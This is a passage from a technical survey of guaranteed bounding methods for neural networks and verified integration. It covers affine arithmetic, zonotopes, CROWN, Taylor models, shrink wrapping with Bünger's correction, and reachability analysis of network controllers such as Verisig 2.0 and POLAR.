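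2. Write the margin as a linear function of the neurons in the last hidden layer.
3. Replace each unstable ReLU with a straight line. If its coefficient is positive, use a line below the graph, and if it is negative, a line above.
4. Use the weights of that layer to rewrite the result in terms of the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Minimise the resulting linear function over the input box.

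CROWN adds up all the paths from a neuron to the output before it replaces that neuron's ReLU. Paths with opposite signs can cancel, just as the coefficients of a shared noise variable can.

The two approaches differ in the lower lines they allow. For z in [−1, 3], both use the upper line 0.75z + 0.75. In DeepZ the lower line must be parallel to it, so it is 0.75z. CROWN can use any lower line αz with α between 0 and 1. Choosing α = 0 proves that ReLU(z) ≥ 0, and α = 1 proves that ReLU(z) − z ≥ 0. Together with the upper line, these give the exact ranges, [0, 3] for ReLU(z) and [0, 1] for ReLU(z) − z. Affine arithmetic must use the same slope to bound both quantities.

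A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make each bound as tight as possible. But every bound needs its own backward pass, whereas a zonotope describes all the outputs and the relations between them at once.

Backward bounds and zonotopes give the same result if the upper and lower lines are parallel and both methods use the same intervals for the hidden neurons. Jordan and colleagues prove a closely related result, that the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope matches the bounds from a method that Kolter and Wong derived from the dual of an optimisation problem.

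For a network with κ layers of at most n neurons, Fingerhut and colleagues give a running time proportional to n²qκ for a zonotope with q noise variables, and to n³κ² for CROWN. In the worst case, q is proportional to the total number of neurons, so the two running times are of the same order. But stable neurons add no noise variables, so zonotopes are often faster.

### The experiments of Krukowski and colleagues

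Krukowski and colleagues compared IBP, affine arithmetic and doubletons on four sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN), and 1,797 digits of 8 × 8 pixels each. For the 8 × 8 digits they used a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. For the other sets they used convolutional networks, mostly a small one, with medium and large versions for MNIST. They trained networks both in the ordinary way and with IBP.

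Most tests used inputs near a decision boundary, where the network is least certain. The researchers picked one image from each class, drew lines from one of them to the others, and took a point near the boundary on each line. They measured the widest interval among the output probabilities at each point, then averaged these widths. A width of 1 is useless because every probability lies between 0 and 1.

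IBP reached this useless width even for fairly small changes to the image, while affine arithmetic still gave informative bounds for large ones. Affine arithmetic's advantage was greatest for networks trained in the ordinary way. As the radius used in IBP training increased, the difference between the methods shrank, but the networks became harder to train to good accuracy.

Affine arithmetic and doubletons gave nearly identical bounds, but affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks. Doubletons took unacceptably long even for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so Krukowski and colleagues recommend affine arithmetic.

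To judge how loose the affine bounds still were, they computed the smallest box containing the outputs of 1,000 random inputs. On the medium and large MNIST networks, the bounds came close to this box. But the box can be much smaller than the true range of outputs, particularly when the network has many inputs. For a linear function that depends equally on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, 1,000 random samples typically cover only about 7 per cent of the range. The affine bounds may therefore be tighter than the comparison suggests.

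### Earlier affine and rounding-safe methods

Krukowski and colleagues present affine arithmetic as a classical method that they adapt to networks. Singh and colleagues had done this for ReLU networks six years earlier with DeepZ. Krukowski and colleagues cite that paper as work on certified training, and they compare their bounds with neither DeepZ nor CROWN. Their results therefore show that the method improves on IBP, but not whether it improves on the verifiers in use at the time.

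Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, published affine bounds with rounding control eight months before Krukowski and colleagues, who believed their own approach was the first to account for rounding errors and obtain guaranteed bounds. Szász and Bánhelyi describe two ways to control rounding: storing each coefficient as an interval, or adding an extra error term after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) also describes zonotope verifiers with extra terms for rounding errors, although it disputes that these make the results reliable for deployed networks. The new contributions of Krukowski and colleagues are mainly the use of doubletons and the calculation of how fast IBP bounds grow in random orthogonal layers.

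Szász and Bánhelyi also report widths as numbers. They tested six networks, including the three below, whose names give the number of layers and the neurons per layer. Their "separate" method keeps one linear function for each neuron's lower bound and another for its upper bound, without shared noise variables. It sets the lower function of an unstable ReLU to 0.

| Network (ordinary training) | Input width | Interval | Separate | Affine | Symbolic |
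|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | 0.02 | 4.70 | 1.15 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 3 × 50 | 0.1 | 24.31 | 12.83 | 14.14 | 2.5 |
| 4 × 1024 | 0.02 | 1,088.51 | 123.84 | 9.35 | 1.20 |
| 4 × 1024 | 0.1 | 5,385.14 | 2,260.3 | 843.41 | 4.85 |
| 6 × 500 | 0.02 | 35.15 | 2.83 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 6 × 500 | 0.1 | 315.58 | 101.89 | 131.77 | 0.41 |

On average across the six networks, affine arithmetic made the output intervals about 108 times narrower than interval arithmetic did for the narrow inputs, but only about 6 times narrower for the wide ones. Wider inputs make more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds new noise. For two of the networks in the table, the separate method gave narrower bounds than affine arithmetic on the wide inputs. This fits the trade-off between slopes, because a lower bound of exactly 0 helps more when z can be very negative.

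The last column is puzzling. As Szász and Bánhelyi describe it, the symbolic method uses the same approximation of ReLU as the affine one, except that its new variable ranges over [0, λ|l|] instead of being centred on 0. Apart from rounding, the two methods should give the same widths, but for the wide inputs on the 4 × 1024 network the widths differ by a factor of more than 170, which they don't explain. Their results are therefore good evidence that tracking dependence helps, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

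### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Fingerhut and colleagues measured zonotopes, CROWN and α-CROWN on the same small networks in 2026. Each network had one input and was trained to fit a wavy curve. The table shows the width of the bounds divided by the width of the range of sampled outputs, for input intervals of radius 0.05. With only one input, dense sampling comes close to the true range.

| Layers | Zonotope | CROWN | α-CROWN |
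|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.001 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.002 |
| 8 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.002 |

The bounds from zonotopes and CROWN still loosen with depth, but slowly. At eight layers they are 44 and 26 per cent too wide, respectively. Adjusting the slopes removes almost all of this excess, but takes about 80 times as long as CROWN (4.3 seconds per input interval, up from 0.05). These networks are tiny and have a special structure, so the figures don't carry over directly to image classifiers.

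For larger networks, linear relaxation can still give very loose bounds because it also contains a boxing step. CROWN chooses the line for each ReLU from that neuron's interval alone, so the line has to be valid for combinations of neuron values that never occur. Jordan and colleagues replaced these intervals with zonotopes. Finding the exact minimum over a zonotope after a ReLU layer is as hard as verifying a two-layer network, which is NP-hard, so they split the zonotope into smaller groups of neurons, such as pairs. Their bounds were tighter than those of earlier methods that used boxes.

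The loss is especially large when the input set is a ball, because the corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that α-CROWN's best choice of lines would lose nothing at a ReLU layer if the layer's inputs really did fill a box, so the looseness comes from the box. The paper's method keeps the tilted set that the weights produce and chooses lines that only have to be valid on that set.

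They tested the new method by counting the images for which a verifier could prove that the classifier is correct and robust. On an MNIST network trained against attacks, α-CROWN proved this for none of the images, an earlier method that uses upright ellipsoids for 33 per cent, and the new method for 90.5 per cent. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 98.5 per cent. On a CIFAR-10 network the figures were 0.5, 9 and 39.5 per cent, with a limit of 63.5 per cent. There the new method took about 25 seconds per image, ten times as long as α-CROWN.

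Tighter bounds don't always save work, however. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses zonotopes whose noise variables must also satisfy linear inequalities, and splits hard problems into smaller ones. It compared exact bounds on these sets with a quick approximation on 45 problems about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Both versions solved every problem and needed almost the same number of subproblems on average, 276.98 with exact bounds and 277.58 with the approximation. The exact version was much slower, at 823 seconds per problem.

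Most leading verifiers now build on linear dependence in some form. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools in the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It combines α-CROWN's bounds with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases. PyRAT, which offers both zonotopes and a version of DeepPoly, came third. The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the bounds, because it also depends on how well each tool splits problems and finds counterexamples.

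## What do Taylor models add, and where do they fail?

A *Taylor model* uses a polynomial, usually of higher degree than the linear forms of affine arithmetic, and collects all the errors in one interval. This can shrink overestimation by orders of magnitude when large terms cancel, and it can describe sets with curved boundaries. In other cases it gains little or makes the bounds worse. For neural networks, higher degrees are practical only in problems with few inputs, because otherwise the polynomials have too many coefficients.

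### A polynomial with a guaranteed error

A Taylor model of a function f on an input box consists of a polynomial p of degree at most d and a *remainder interval* I that contains f(x) − p(x) for every x in the box. Usually p is the Taylor polynomial of f at the centre of the box, which matches the value and derivatives of f there up to order d. Neumaier traces the idea to Lanford, around 1980. Since 1996, Martin Berz, Kyoko Makino and their colleagues have popularised it under its present name with COSY INFINITY, a software package designed for beam physics.

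Suppose f has the Taylor model (p, I) and g has (q, J).

- **Sum:** The polynomial is p + q and the remainder interval is I + J.
- **Product:** Multiply out pq and keep the terms up to degree d. The remainder interval is the sum of four bounds: one on the discarded terms, the range of p times J, the range of q times I, and I times J.

The coefficients of a Taylor model's polynomial are single numbers, so equal terms with opposite signs cancel as in algebra. Only the remainder follows the rules of interval arithmetic. On a computer, the remainder must also account for the rounding errors in the coefficients.

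Neher and colleagues multiply two quadratic models on [−ln 2, ln 2], which is about [−0.693, 0.693]:

- eˣ: 1 + x + x²/2, with remainder [−0.112, 0.112]
- cos x: 1 − x²/2, with remainder [0, 0.010]

The polynomials multiply to 1 + x − x³/2 − x⁴/4, because the x² terms cancel. Discarding the last two terms leaves 1 + x as the new polynomial. Those terms contribute about [−0.225, 0.167] to the remainder, and the other three bounds bring it to about [−0.34, 0.30]. The published remainder, [−0.295, 0.485], is the result of an arithmetic slip. The true difference between eˣ cos x and 1 + x lies between −0.155 and 0.078, so the remainder is nearly three times as wide as it needs to be.

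Inserting one Taylor model into another is safe only if the outer model's remainder is valid for every value the inner one can take. For e^(cos x), inserting the model of cos x into the model of the exponential gives [2.339, 2.662] at x = 0, which doesn't contain the correct value, e ≈ 2.718. The exponential's remainder is valid only for arguments up to 0.693, but cos x reaches 1. Neher and colleagues recompute that remainder on [−1, 1], which widens it from ±0.112 to ±0.454 and makes the result correct. A neural network is a composition of functions, so a verifier has to check at every activation that the remainder is valid for all possible inputs to that activation.

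### When large terms cancel

Neumaier's earlier example of cancellation, 1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²), is always 0, so any width in its bounds is overestimation. Here x again ranges over [−0.1, 0.1].

**Interval arithmetic.** As before, the result is [1.818, 2.222] − [2, 2.0202] = [−0.202, 0.222]. (Neumaier's formula for the upper end, 2r²/(1 − r²) with r = 0.1, would give 0.020. The correct formula is 2r/(1 − r).)

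The centred form, an older method, writes f(x) as f(0) + s(x)·x, where s(x) is the slope of the line between the points on the graph at 0 and x, and uses interval arithmetic to bound only the slope. Here f(0) = 0 and s(x) lies in [−0.404, 0.404], so f(x) lies in [−0.0404, 0.0404].

**Cubic Taylor model.** The three fractions expand as follows:

- 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − x³ + x⁴/(1 + x)
- 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴/(1 − x)
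- 2/(1 − x²) = 2 + 2x² + 2x⁴/(1 − x²)

Adding the first two polynomials and subtracting the third gives exactly 0, so only the last terms remain. They are small because x⁴ is at most 0.0001.

| Method | Bounds on an expression that is always 0 |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.202, 0.222] |
| Centred form | [−0.0404, 0.0404] |
| Taylor model, degree 1 | [−0.0202, 0.0222] |
| Taylor model, degree 3 | [−0.000202, 0.000222] |
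| Taylor model, degree 5 | [−0.00000202, 0.00000222] |

The overestimation doesn't disappear. It moves into a remainder that shrinks a hundredfold with every two extra degrees.

Raising the degree helps far less when there is little cancellation. For 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x) on the same interval, the true range has a half-width of 0.076. Interval arithmetic gives 0.126, a centred form gives 0.087, and a cubic Taylor model gives 0.080. Raising the degree further hardly changes this. Neumaier concludes that in such cases the gain doesn't justify the much greater computation. He suggests starting with a centred form, computing a bound on its overestimation, and adding a degree only if that bound is too large.

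### When a higher degree makes the bound worse

A Taylor model requires bounding a polynomial instead of f, and the polynomial may have a dependency problem that the original formula lacked. The formula (1 + x)⁴ contains x only once, so interval arithmetic gives its exact range. Expanded as 1 + x(4 + x(6 + x(4 + x))), the formula contains x four times, and interval evaluation on [−0.1, 0.1] gives a range about 15 per cent too wide.

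The function 1/(1 + x + 100x²) causes more serious trouble. On [−0.1, 0.1] its range is about [0.476, 1.003], and interval arithmetic gives [0.476, 1.111]. The Taylor series begins

1 − x − 99x² + 199x³ + 9,701x⁴ − …

At x = 0.1 these terms are 1, −0.1, −0.99, 0.199 and 0.970. They don't approach zero, because the coefficients grow as fast as the powers of x shrink. The denominator is zero at two complex numbers of absolute value 0.1, and a Taylor series converges only up to the nearest such point. The series therefore diverges at both ends of the interval.

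For each degree, one can write the error as an exact fraction and bound its numerator and denominator with interval arithmetic. Adding the separate bounds on the polynomial's terms gives these results:

| Method | Bounds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.476, 1.003] | 0.53 |
| Interval arithmetic | [0.476, 1.111] | 0.63 |
| Centred form | [−0.222, 2.222] | 2.44 |
| Taylor model, degree 1 | [−0.31, 1.21] | 1.52 |
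| Taylor model, degree 2 | [−0.31, 2.42] | 2.73 |
| Taylor model, degree 3 | [−0.51, 2.60] | 3.11 |
| Taylor model, degree 4 | [−1.70, 2.60] | 4.29 |

All of these bounds are correct, but the simplest method gives the tightest one. Splitting the input interval would help, because the terms shrink again on a shorter interval. Neumaier also recommends moving high-degree terms with large coefficients into the remainder during the calculation. He thinks Taylor models work best for complicated functions whose inputs are uncertain by up to a few per cent.

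### The dispute over wrapping

Berz and Makino applied Taylor models mainly to differential equations. Their solver represents the state at each moment as a polynomial in the starting values, plus a remainder. A polynomial of degree 2 or more can describe a bent or twisted set, whereas boxes and zonotopes are always convex, so they also have to cover the hollow side of a bend.

Berz claimed that Taylor models lead to a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect". The most striking evidence was a 2001 computation in which his group found guaranteed bounds on the path of a near-Earth asteroid over ten years. They used a detailed model of the solar system, and the bounds widened only moderately. AWA, Lohner's interval solver, could follow a much simpler model of an orbit for only about a year. After Makino tuned both programs, AWA completed about three revolutions of the asteroid. The Taylor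 model solver took about 60 times as much computing time, but its overestimation per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller.

Neumaier called the general claim unfounded because no theory and very few examples supported it. He argued against it using a system that multiplies the state by a fixed matrix at every step. If the starting state is a linear function of the inputs, all later states are too, so higher-degree terms don't help. The Taylor model tracks the linear part almost exactly, but rounding errors enter the remainder interval, which then grows as boxes do in interval arithmetic. For Neumaier's matrix from the section on layer-by-layer growth, the remainder interval grows roughly tenfold per step.

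He therefore distinguished two kinds of wrapping. Taylor models can greatly reduce the wrapping caused by enclosing curved sets in straight-sided ones, but they don't reduce the wrapping of the remainder itself. He attributed the asteroid result both to the ability to represent curved sets and to *shrink wrapping*, a technique that was not part of Taylor model arithmetic. When he first wrote his criticism, Berz's group had not published enough detail for outsiders to check that the technique was rigorous, and he argued that the result could not be trusted until they did. Lectures in 2002 supplied much of the missing detail.

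### Shrink wrapping and preconditioning

Shrink wrapping removes the remainder interval by slightly enlarging the polynomial part. It takes four steps:

1. Subtract the polynomial's constant term, so that the set is centred near the origin.
2. Multiply by the inverse of the matrix of linear coefficients. The polynomial becomes x plus small nonlinear terms.
3. Find a factor q slightly above 1 that enlarges the polynomial's range enough to cover the old range and the remainder together.
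4. Undo the first two steps and set the remainder to zero, apart from rounding errors.

A larger starting set can lead to tighter bounds later. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives a simple example. Take x in [−1, 1] with a remainder of ±0.1 and multiply this Taylor model by itself. The product has the polynomial x² and the remainder ±0.21, so the bounds are [−0.21, 1.21]. The lower bound is negative because the multiplication rule treats the two errors as independent. Shrink wrapping first replaces x ± 0.1 with 1.1x, which has the same range. The square is then 1.21x², with bounds [0, 1.21].

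However, step 2 has the same weakness as the simplest version of Lohner's moving coordinates. If a system shrinks distances quickly in one direction and slowly in another, the axes become almost parallel and the inverse magnifies the remainder enormously. Neumaier expected this problem, and Berz and Makino developed *preconditioning* to deal with it. The solver now describes the set by two Taylor models, one inserted into the other. The inner model records how the current state depends on the original inputs, while the outer one describes a simple set that contains the current states. Each time step then proceeds as follows:

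1. Advance only the outer model through the differential equation.
2. Compute perpendicular axes from its linear part by QR factorisation, as in Lohner's method.
3. Keep these axes in the outer model and move everything else, including the remainder, into the inner one.
4. Rescale so that the inner model's range fits inside the outer model's input box.

Neher and colleagues tested the three versions on linear systems with three coordinates, each starting in [0.999, 1.001]. The table gives the bounds on the first coordinate at time 100.

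| System | No remedy | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction | ±4 × 10²² | ±2 × 10¹¹¹ | [0.1456, 0.1473] |
| Rotation | ±8 × 10³⁶ | [1.4922, 1.4952] | [1.4922, 1.4952] |
| Contraction and rotation | ±9 × 10⁴³ | ±2 × 10¹⁰⁷ | [1.3459, 1.3486] |

These results support Neumaier on both points. Taylor models without a remedy failed on all three systems, and shrink wrapping helped only with pure rotation. Neher and colleagues could not explain why Taylor models without a remedy failed on pure contraction, where even the simplest interval solver succeeded. With QR preconditioning, the bounds matched those of Lohner's interval solver to every digit shown, as theory predicts for linear systems, where the two methods treat errors the same way.

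Higher degrees help on nonlinear systems. For the equations u′ = v and v′ = u², with starting values within 0.05 of 1 and −1, Lohner's solver stopped at time 3.75. The preconditioned Taylor model solver continued to time 6, with bounds that followed the bent shape of the true set.

Berz and Makino also proposed *blunting*, which keeps the skewed axes of the set but pushes them apart when they become too close to parallel. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher compared its error growth with that of the QR method in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* (2016). A blunting factor controls how far each axis moves towards the corresponding perpendicular one. For linear systems whose eigenvalues all have different absolute values, the two methods behave more alike as this factor grows. A factor of 1 guarantees well-separated axes when there are few coordinates, but a factor of 0.001 can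 leave them almost parallel. Their analysis doesn't cover nonlinear systems, for which people mainly use Taylor models.

### Bünger's correction

The published theorem behind shrink wrapping is false. After step 2, the polynomial part is a map M that takes each point x of the box B = [−1, 1]ⁿ to x plus small nonlinear terms. Makino and Berz gave a formula for q and stated that the scaled set qM(B) covers M(B) plus the remainder. Their proof starts from a smaller box inside M(B). Multiplying by q moves the sides of this box outwards, and they concluded that the boundary of M(B) moves outwards at least as far in every coordinate direction. Bünger points out that this holds for boxes but can fail for other shapes.

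One of his counterexamples has two coordinates and a remainder of ±0.005 in each:

M(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + 0.1(x₁² − x₂²))

The corner (1, 1) stays where it is, so the point (0.995, 1.005) belongs to the set that needs covering. The formula gives q ≈ 1.0069. For q·M(x₁, x₂) to equal this point, x₁ would have to be about 0.988 and x₂ about 1.0005, which is outside the box, so the enlarged set misses the point. The miss is tiny, but the solver could therefore drop true solutions and still report its result as proved. Bünger shows that such examples exist however small the nonlinear terms and the remainder are.

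His repair stretches the input box before applying the map, so it uses M(qB) in place of q·M(B). Suppose the remainder is ±r in each of n coordinates and every partial derivative of the nonlinear terms is at most t in absolute value on the stretched box, with nt < 1. Then it is enough to choose

q = 1 + r/(1 − nt).

The proof takes any point of M(B), adds any error up to r, and uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to find an input in qB that M maps exactly to the result. In the counterexample, this gives q ≈ 1.0084, only slightly more than before.

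Bünger built the corrected method into a solver called verifyode and tested it on the asteroid 1997 XF11, using a simplified model in which only the Sun attracts it. He compared the results with published ones for three other solvers, including RIOT, a Taylor model program that relied on the faulty theorem. The table gives the width, initially 10⁻⁷, of the bounds on the asteroid's first coordinate.

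| Solver | Width after 2.75 years | Width after 5.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| AWA (intervals, Lohner) | 0.000046 | 0.00089 |
| COSY, original shrink wrapping | 0.00019 | failed |
| COSY, QR preconditioning and blunting | 0.000049 | 0.00015 |
| RIOT, original shrink wrapping | 0.000041 | 0.0086 |
| verifyode, corrected shrink wrapping | 0.000043 | 0.00012 |

After 5.5 years, the bounds from verifyode lie inside those from the preconditioned version of COSY, so there is no sign that the flaw spoiled that result. AWA took about five seconds, while each of the Taylor model solvers that finished needed close to an hour or more. Over longer periods, preconditioning mattered most. AWA broke down after 7.4 years and verifyode after about 7.6, but preconditioned COSY reached 23 years. Bünger later added several kinds of preconditioning to verifyode, described in *Preconditioning of Taylor models, implementation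 and test cases* (2021).

### Kinks and coefficient counts in networks

ReLU has no Taylor expansion at 0, because its slope jumps there from 0 to 1. This doesn't rule out Taylor models altogether. Bünger's definition requires only a continuous function, a polynomial and a valid error interval, and the polynomial need not come from a Taylor expansion. On [−1, 1], for example:

- ReLU(z) = z/2 + 1/4, with an error of at most 1/4
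- ReLU(z) = z/2 + z²/2 + 1/16, with an error of at most 1/16

The first line is the affine approximation with the usual slope, and the quadratic term reduces its error by a factor of four. Tools for verifying controllers use polynomial approximations of this kind. Halving the input interval divides the error of a quadratic model by about eight for a smooth function, but only by two for ReLU if the kink stays in the middle. The graph around the kink looks the same at every scale, so raising the degree doesn't make the error shrink faster, which is its main advantage for smooth functions.

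Taylor models work better for smooth activations such as tanh than for ReLU. If the input to a tanh neuron varies by at most 0.035 either way, a linear Taylor model has an error of at most 0.0005. The best straight line for a ReLU whose input varies over [−0.035, 0.035] has an error of almost 0.009, nearly 20 times as much.

The number of coefficients is a problem for both. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has up to (n + d choose d) of them, and a verifier needs one polynomial for every neuron.

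| Inputs | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 70 |
| 784 | 785 | 308,505 | 80,931,145 | about 16 billion |

Taylor models can therefore easily handle a controller with four inputs. For a digit classifier with 784 input pixels, a single layer of 500 neurons would need about 154 million coefficients at degree 2. Neumaier notes that many coefficients may be zero or negligible in a sparse problem, but in a fully connected network every neuron generally depends on every input.

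### Taylor and affine bounds for obstacle problems

A network with two or three inputs avoids the coefficient problem, and such networks are common in scientific computing. In *Certified neural approximations for parabolic obstacle problems*, Damircheli (2026) studies tanh networks that approximate how a quantity changes in time and space while staying above a given obstacle. Such problems describe the moving boundary of melting ice and a membrane that presses against a rigid body. The networks come without any error guarantee, so Damircheli proves that certain integrals, which measure how badly a network violates the equations, limit its error. Damircheli bounds each integral by dividing time and space into small cells, bounding the integrand on each cell with linear Taylor models, and adding up the results.

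This worked well on a melting problem with one space dimension. With about 262,000 cells, it proved that for all three trained networks, the error in the flux (the flow of heat) was at most 26 per cent of the size of the true flux. The bounds on the individual integrals were only 4 to 7 per cent above ordinary numerical estimates.

A problem in two space dimensions, in which the region away from the obstacle is an expanding disk, was much harder. Proving flux errors below 28 to 34 per cent took 8 million cells and more than four and a half hours per network. Even then, in the network that Damircheli examined most closely, the bound on one integral was about 100 times its numerical estimate. The looseness came mainly from the small remainders, which wrap from layer to layer as the boxes in IBP do. The tanh approximations were not the cause, since the inputs to the neurons varied very little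 within a cell.

Affine arithmetic can cancel these remainders by giving each one its own noise variable. Damircheli compared it with linear and quadratic Taylor models on one of the disk networks:

- **Affine forms** tightened the bounds on the integrals by factors of 7 to 140 on the same 10,000 cells, but each cell took 7 to 28 times as long. In about 24 minutes, linear Taylor models could process 581,000 cells and affine forms only 30,000. The resulting bounds on the flux error were 1.41 and 18.5 times the size of the true flux.
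- **Quadratic Taylor models** took 3 to 6 times as long per cell as linear ones. Using them only on the 145,000 cells that contributed most to the flux bound, out of 3.5 million, lowered the bound on the gradient error from 64 to 57 per cent. For the same computing effort, this helped at least twice as much as splitting more cells, and about ten times as much as using quadratic models on randomly chosen cells.

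Plain interval arithmetic served only as a check on the software. In every case Damircheli tested, the linear Taylor model bounded a whole cell more tightly than interval arithmetic did with the cell split into 512 parts.

Quick bounds on many cells therefore work better than careful bounds on few, but this depends on having few inputs. Halving a cell in all three directions gives 8 cells, whereas halving a box of images in all 784 directions would give 2⁷⁸⁴. The timings also come from a single network and one implementation of each method.

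The final test used a problem with no known exact solution. The bounds on the integrals were within 3 per cent of their numerical estimates, but the proved limits on the error were about seven times a proved lower bound on the size of the solution. Comparison with a conventional solver showed that the networks themselves were wrong, with flux errors of about 125 per cent, even though training had cut the loss by a factor of more than 360. The solver took about two seconds, while certifying each network took around 14 minutes.

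## What happens when a network controls a system over time?

A network that controls a machine repeatedly reads the machine's state and sets a control, such as a torque. The *reachable set* is all the states the system can be in at a given time if it starts from a given set of states. To prove that a drone will stay clear of an obstacle, a verifier needs an outer approximation of this set, meaning a set that contains it. Looseness in the approximation carries over from one moment to the next, so the verifier has to track how the control depends on the state as well as bound the network tightly.

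### One cycle of the loop

The machine or process under control is called the *plant*, and a differential equation describes how it moves. The network usually acts at fixed intervals and holds its control constant in between. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, describe the standard way to bound such a system:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Bound the network's output on that set.
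3. Solve the differential equation with guaranteed bounds for all these states and controls, up to the end of the control period.
4. Use the set at the end of the period as the starting set for the next cycle.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system reaches a given state, so practical tools compute outer approximations of the reachable states over a limited number of cycles.

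This use of networks is the closest to classical verified integration. Lohner's solver and Taylor models were designed for step 3, and step 2 adds only a few more operations to each time step. The calculation is very deep. One of Huang and colleagues' tests passes a set through three hidden layers in each of 50 cycles, which makes 150 hidden layers with a differential equation after every third one. But the plant has only 12 state variables, so polynomials in the starting state are still practical to compute.

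### The lost link between state and control

Suppose the plant is x′ = u, the network computes u = −x, and the control period is half a second. After one period the state is x + 0.5u = 0.5x, so the controller halves the distance to 0 in every cycle. If the state starts anywhere in [−1, 1], the true set of possible states after ten cycles is about [−0.001, 0.001].

A verifier that handles the plant and the network separately first finds that u lies in [−1, 1]. It then adds [−1, 1] and 0.5 · [−1, 1] to get [−1.5, 1.5]. The bound grows by half in every cycle and reaches ±57.7 after ten. A better method for bounding the network wouldn't help, because the interval for u already matches the network's range on each input interval. The bound grows because the verifier treats x and u as independent, although a positive x always comes with a negative u. This is the dependency problem, with x occurring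 once in the plant and once in the network.

A Taylor model can keep this fact. If the starting state is t and the verifier replaces the network with −x and an error of at most 0.01, the terms in t cancel correctly, and the bound after ten cycles is ±0.57. Almost all of this comes from the remainder interval, which still grows by half per cycle because the calculation treats its occurrences in the plant and the network as independent errors. Giving each error its own noise variable throughout the loop would reduce the bound to ±0.011.

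*POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) divides the tools for this problem into two groups. Range methods compute a set for the states and a set for the controls, often by combining an existing network verifier with an existing solver. Functional methods approximate the current state as a function of the starting state and time. Range methods are easier to build and often work well on simple problems, but their errors accumulate quickly if the plant is nonlinear or the starting set is large. Functional methods handle these cases better but require more computation per step.

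### A local polynomial for the controller

Souradeep Dutta and colleagues published an early functional method in 2019. Their tool, Sherlock, samples states from the current set, runs the network on them, and fits a polynomial to its outputs by regression. It adds an error interval that covers the difference between the polynomial and the network. The solver can then treat the controller as a polynomial with a small error, and the state and control remain functions of the same variables.

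Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues point out in *Verisig 2.0* that methods that sample the network's inputs work well for a few state variables but cannot cover a high-dimensional set densely enough. A grid with ten values per variable needs 100 samples for two variables and a trillion for twelve.

Verisig 2.0 avoids sampling by passing a Taylor model through the network one layer at a time. Each tanh or sigmoid neuron gets its own Taylor polynomial and error interval. At every layer, the tool applies the preconditioning described in the previous section to slow the growth of the remainder. It separates the linear part of the set into perpendicular axes and a triangular matrix, applies the activation to the axes, and recombines the parts.

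The tool also uses a simplified form of shrink wrapping, which replaces the whole set with its bounding box and describes that box with new variables and no remainder. A bounding box always contains the original set, so Bünger's counterexamples to the published shrink wrapping theorem don't affect this version. But the step reintroduces wrapping and discards the set's dependence on the starting state, so Ivanov and colleagues use it only when the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1 per cent of the set's total range.

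They tested the tool in 2021 on 17 combinations of plant and network. It verified 16 of them, compared with 11 for the original Verisig, which used Taylor models without these two techniques. For the largest problem, a model racing car steered by a network that reads 21 laser distance measurements, the verification time fell from over 14 hours to 57 minutes on 40 processor cores.

### Bernstein polynomials

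Verisig 2.0 needs an activation function with derivatives, so it cannot handle ReLU. POLAR can, because it uses *Bernstein polynomials*, which require only a continuous function. To build one of degree k, the tool evaluates the activation at k + 1 evenly spaced points and adds the values together, weighted by fixed polynomials. Each activation has a single input, so the number of points doesn't depend on the number of state variables.

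For a convex function such as ReLU, a Bernstein polynomial never falls below the function. On an interval that contains 0, the largest difference occurs at 0, where ReLU is 0 and the polynomial has some value p(0). Lowering the polynomial by p(0)/2 therefore gives a Taylor model with an error of exactly ±p(0)/2. On [−1, 1] this works out as follows:

- **Degree 1:** the usual affine approximation, with an error of at most 1/4.
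- **Degree 2:** x²/4 + x/2 + 1/8, with an error of at most 1/8.
- **Degree 4:** an error of at most 3/32.

Bernstein polynomials are useful because their error bound is exact and quick to compute. They are not the most accurate choice, since the quadratic in the previous section had an error of only 1/16.

For smooth activations, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial, combines each with the incoming set, and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder. Huang and colleagues use two cubic approximations of the sigmoid to show why the choice should come after the combination. The approximation with the smaller error of its own leaves the larger remainder, ±0.047 compared with ±0.025. The ±0.047 appears to be too high, since the incoming error is ±0.1 and the sigmoid's slope is at most ¼. Repeating the calculation gives about ±0.026, which is still larger than ±0.025, but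 only slightly.

### Symbolic remainders

POLAR's other technique, *symbolic remainders*, reduces wrapping inside the network. A Taylor model's remainder is a box, and each layer multiplies it by the weights W and by the slopes Q of the activation polynomials. Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic puts a new box around the result every time. POLAR instead stores the original box and the matrix that has acted on it so far. At the next layer, it multiplies the matrices and computes an interval only when it needs one.

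The rotating square shows the difference. Take a remainder box of half-width 1 and rotate it eight times by 45 degrees:

- **Separate bounds:** as before, re-boxing after every rotation gives a final half-width of 16.
- **Matrix product:** the eight rotations make a full turn, so their product is the identity matrix and the final half-width is 1.

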